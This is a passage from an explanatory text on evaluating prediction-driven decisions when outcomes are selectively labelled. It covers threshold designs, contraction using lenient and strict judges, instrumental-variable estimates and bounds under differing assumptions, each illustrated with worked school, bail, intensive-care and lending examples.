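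The system also consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. The warnings probably don't explain most of this gap, although successful warnings would produce one. Among White students with a predicted chance of about 35%, about 80% graduated. Even an effect at the top of the interval would account for only about a quarter of this difference, unless the labels helped students with very low scores much more than those near the boundary.

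The design's main weakness is that it measures the effect only at the threshold. A school can't use it to decide whether to help a student with a score of 0.35. If a lender uses one threshold to set both the interest rate and the credit limit, the design measures only their combined effect.

Perdomo and colleagues couldn't determine why the effect was small or absent. Schools may have done little in response to the scores, or their help may not have worked, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, nobody systematically recorded what schools did. The study also reports that information about schools and districts alone would have identified students just as suitable for help. So even if the labels raised graduation rates, a much simpler policy might have raised them as much.

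### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Decision-makers with different standards provide another natural experiment. If judges receive similar cases, one may release a defendant whom another would jail, and the court then learns how that person behaves.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare an algorithm with human judges, through a method they call contraction. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them fail to appear in court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 700, and 80 fail to appear. To find out how the algorithm would do at the stricter judge's release rate, the evaluator takes these steps:

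1. Rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's risk score.
2. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 700.

If 60 of the 200 had failed to appear, 60 failures remain, compared with the stricter judge's 80, so the algorithm seems to do better at the same release rate. The evaluator didn't have to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved, because the method only removes people from the group with known outcomes.

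The method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, because no judge was that lenient. It also accepts the lenient judge's decision to jail the other 100 people. If the algorithm alone would have released 30 of them, nobody knows how those 30 would have behaved. If the judge jailed them for good reasons that were not in the file, the algorithm would do worse alone than the calculation suggests. The error is small when the algorithm and the lenient judge mostly agree about whom to jail.

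A similar comparison can measure the effect of an action that changes the outcome. Imagine that patients see whichever intensive care consultant is on duty. One consultant admits 60% of them, and 26% of all that consultant's patients die. Another admits 40%, and 30% die. The estimated effect of admission is

(26 − 30) / (60 − 40) = −0.20

or 20 fewer deaths for every 100 extra admissions. This "instrumental variable" estimate works even if the consultants act on facts they don't record. But it requires that the two see similar patients, that they affect survival only through admission, and that the lenient one would admit everyone the strict one would. It also applies only to patients on whom they would disagree, who are probably the borderline cases.

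*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the same idea to train a prediction model rather than evaluate an existing one. All these methods stop working once a single agent makes every decision.

### When only a range is justified

Sometimes the assumptions needed for a single estimate are not believable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only bounds for cases where a judge may have acted on unrecorded information. Its single estimates assume that there is overlap and that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts.

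The simplest bounds fill in every missing outcome first with the best possible value and then with the worst. In the earlier lending example, a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 default. If it had accepted everyone, the other 400 might have added anything from no defaults to 400, so the overall rate would have been between 6% and 46%. Further assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption about the refused applicants | Default rate if the lender had accepted everyone |
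|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| At least as risky as accepted applicants | 10% to 46% |
| Between one and four times as risky | 10% to 22% |
| Between one and three times as risky | 10% to 18% |

In that example, 140 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so the true rate is 20%. The last range is the narrowest, but it is wrong because the refused applicants were 3.5 times as risky as the accepted ones. A table like this lets readers choose the assumption they find believable, whereas a single estimate would hide that choice.

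These bounds concern loans on the lender's usual terms. Bounds on the effect of an action can be much wider. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 patients who were refused intensive care died, so the refusals may have caused as many as 80 deaths or prevented as many as 20. Only outside evidence about the treatment can narrow that range.

Bounds are more useful for comparing two similar agents, because their results can differ only on cases where they make different decisions. A lender could run the old and new versions of its agent on the same 10,000 saved applications and find that they disagree on 300. If one applicant's loan doesn't affect another's, the number of defaults under the two versions can differ by at most 300, or 3% of all applications.
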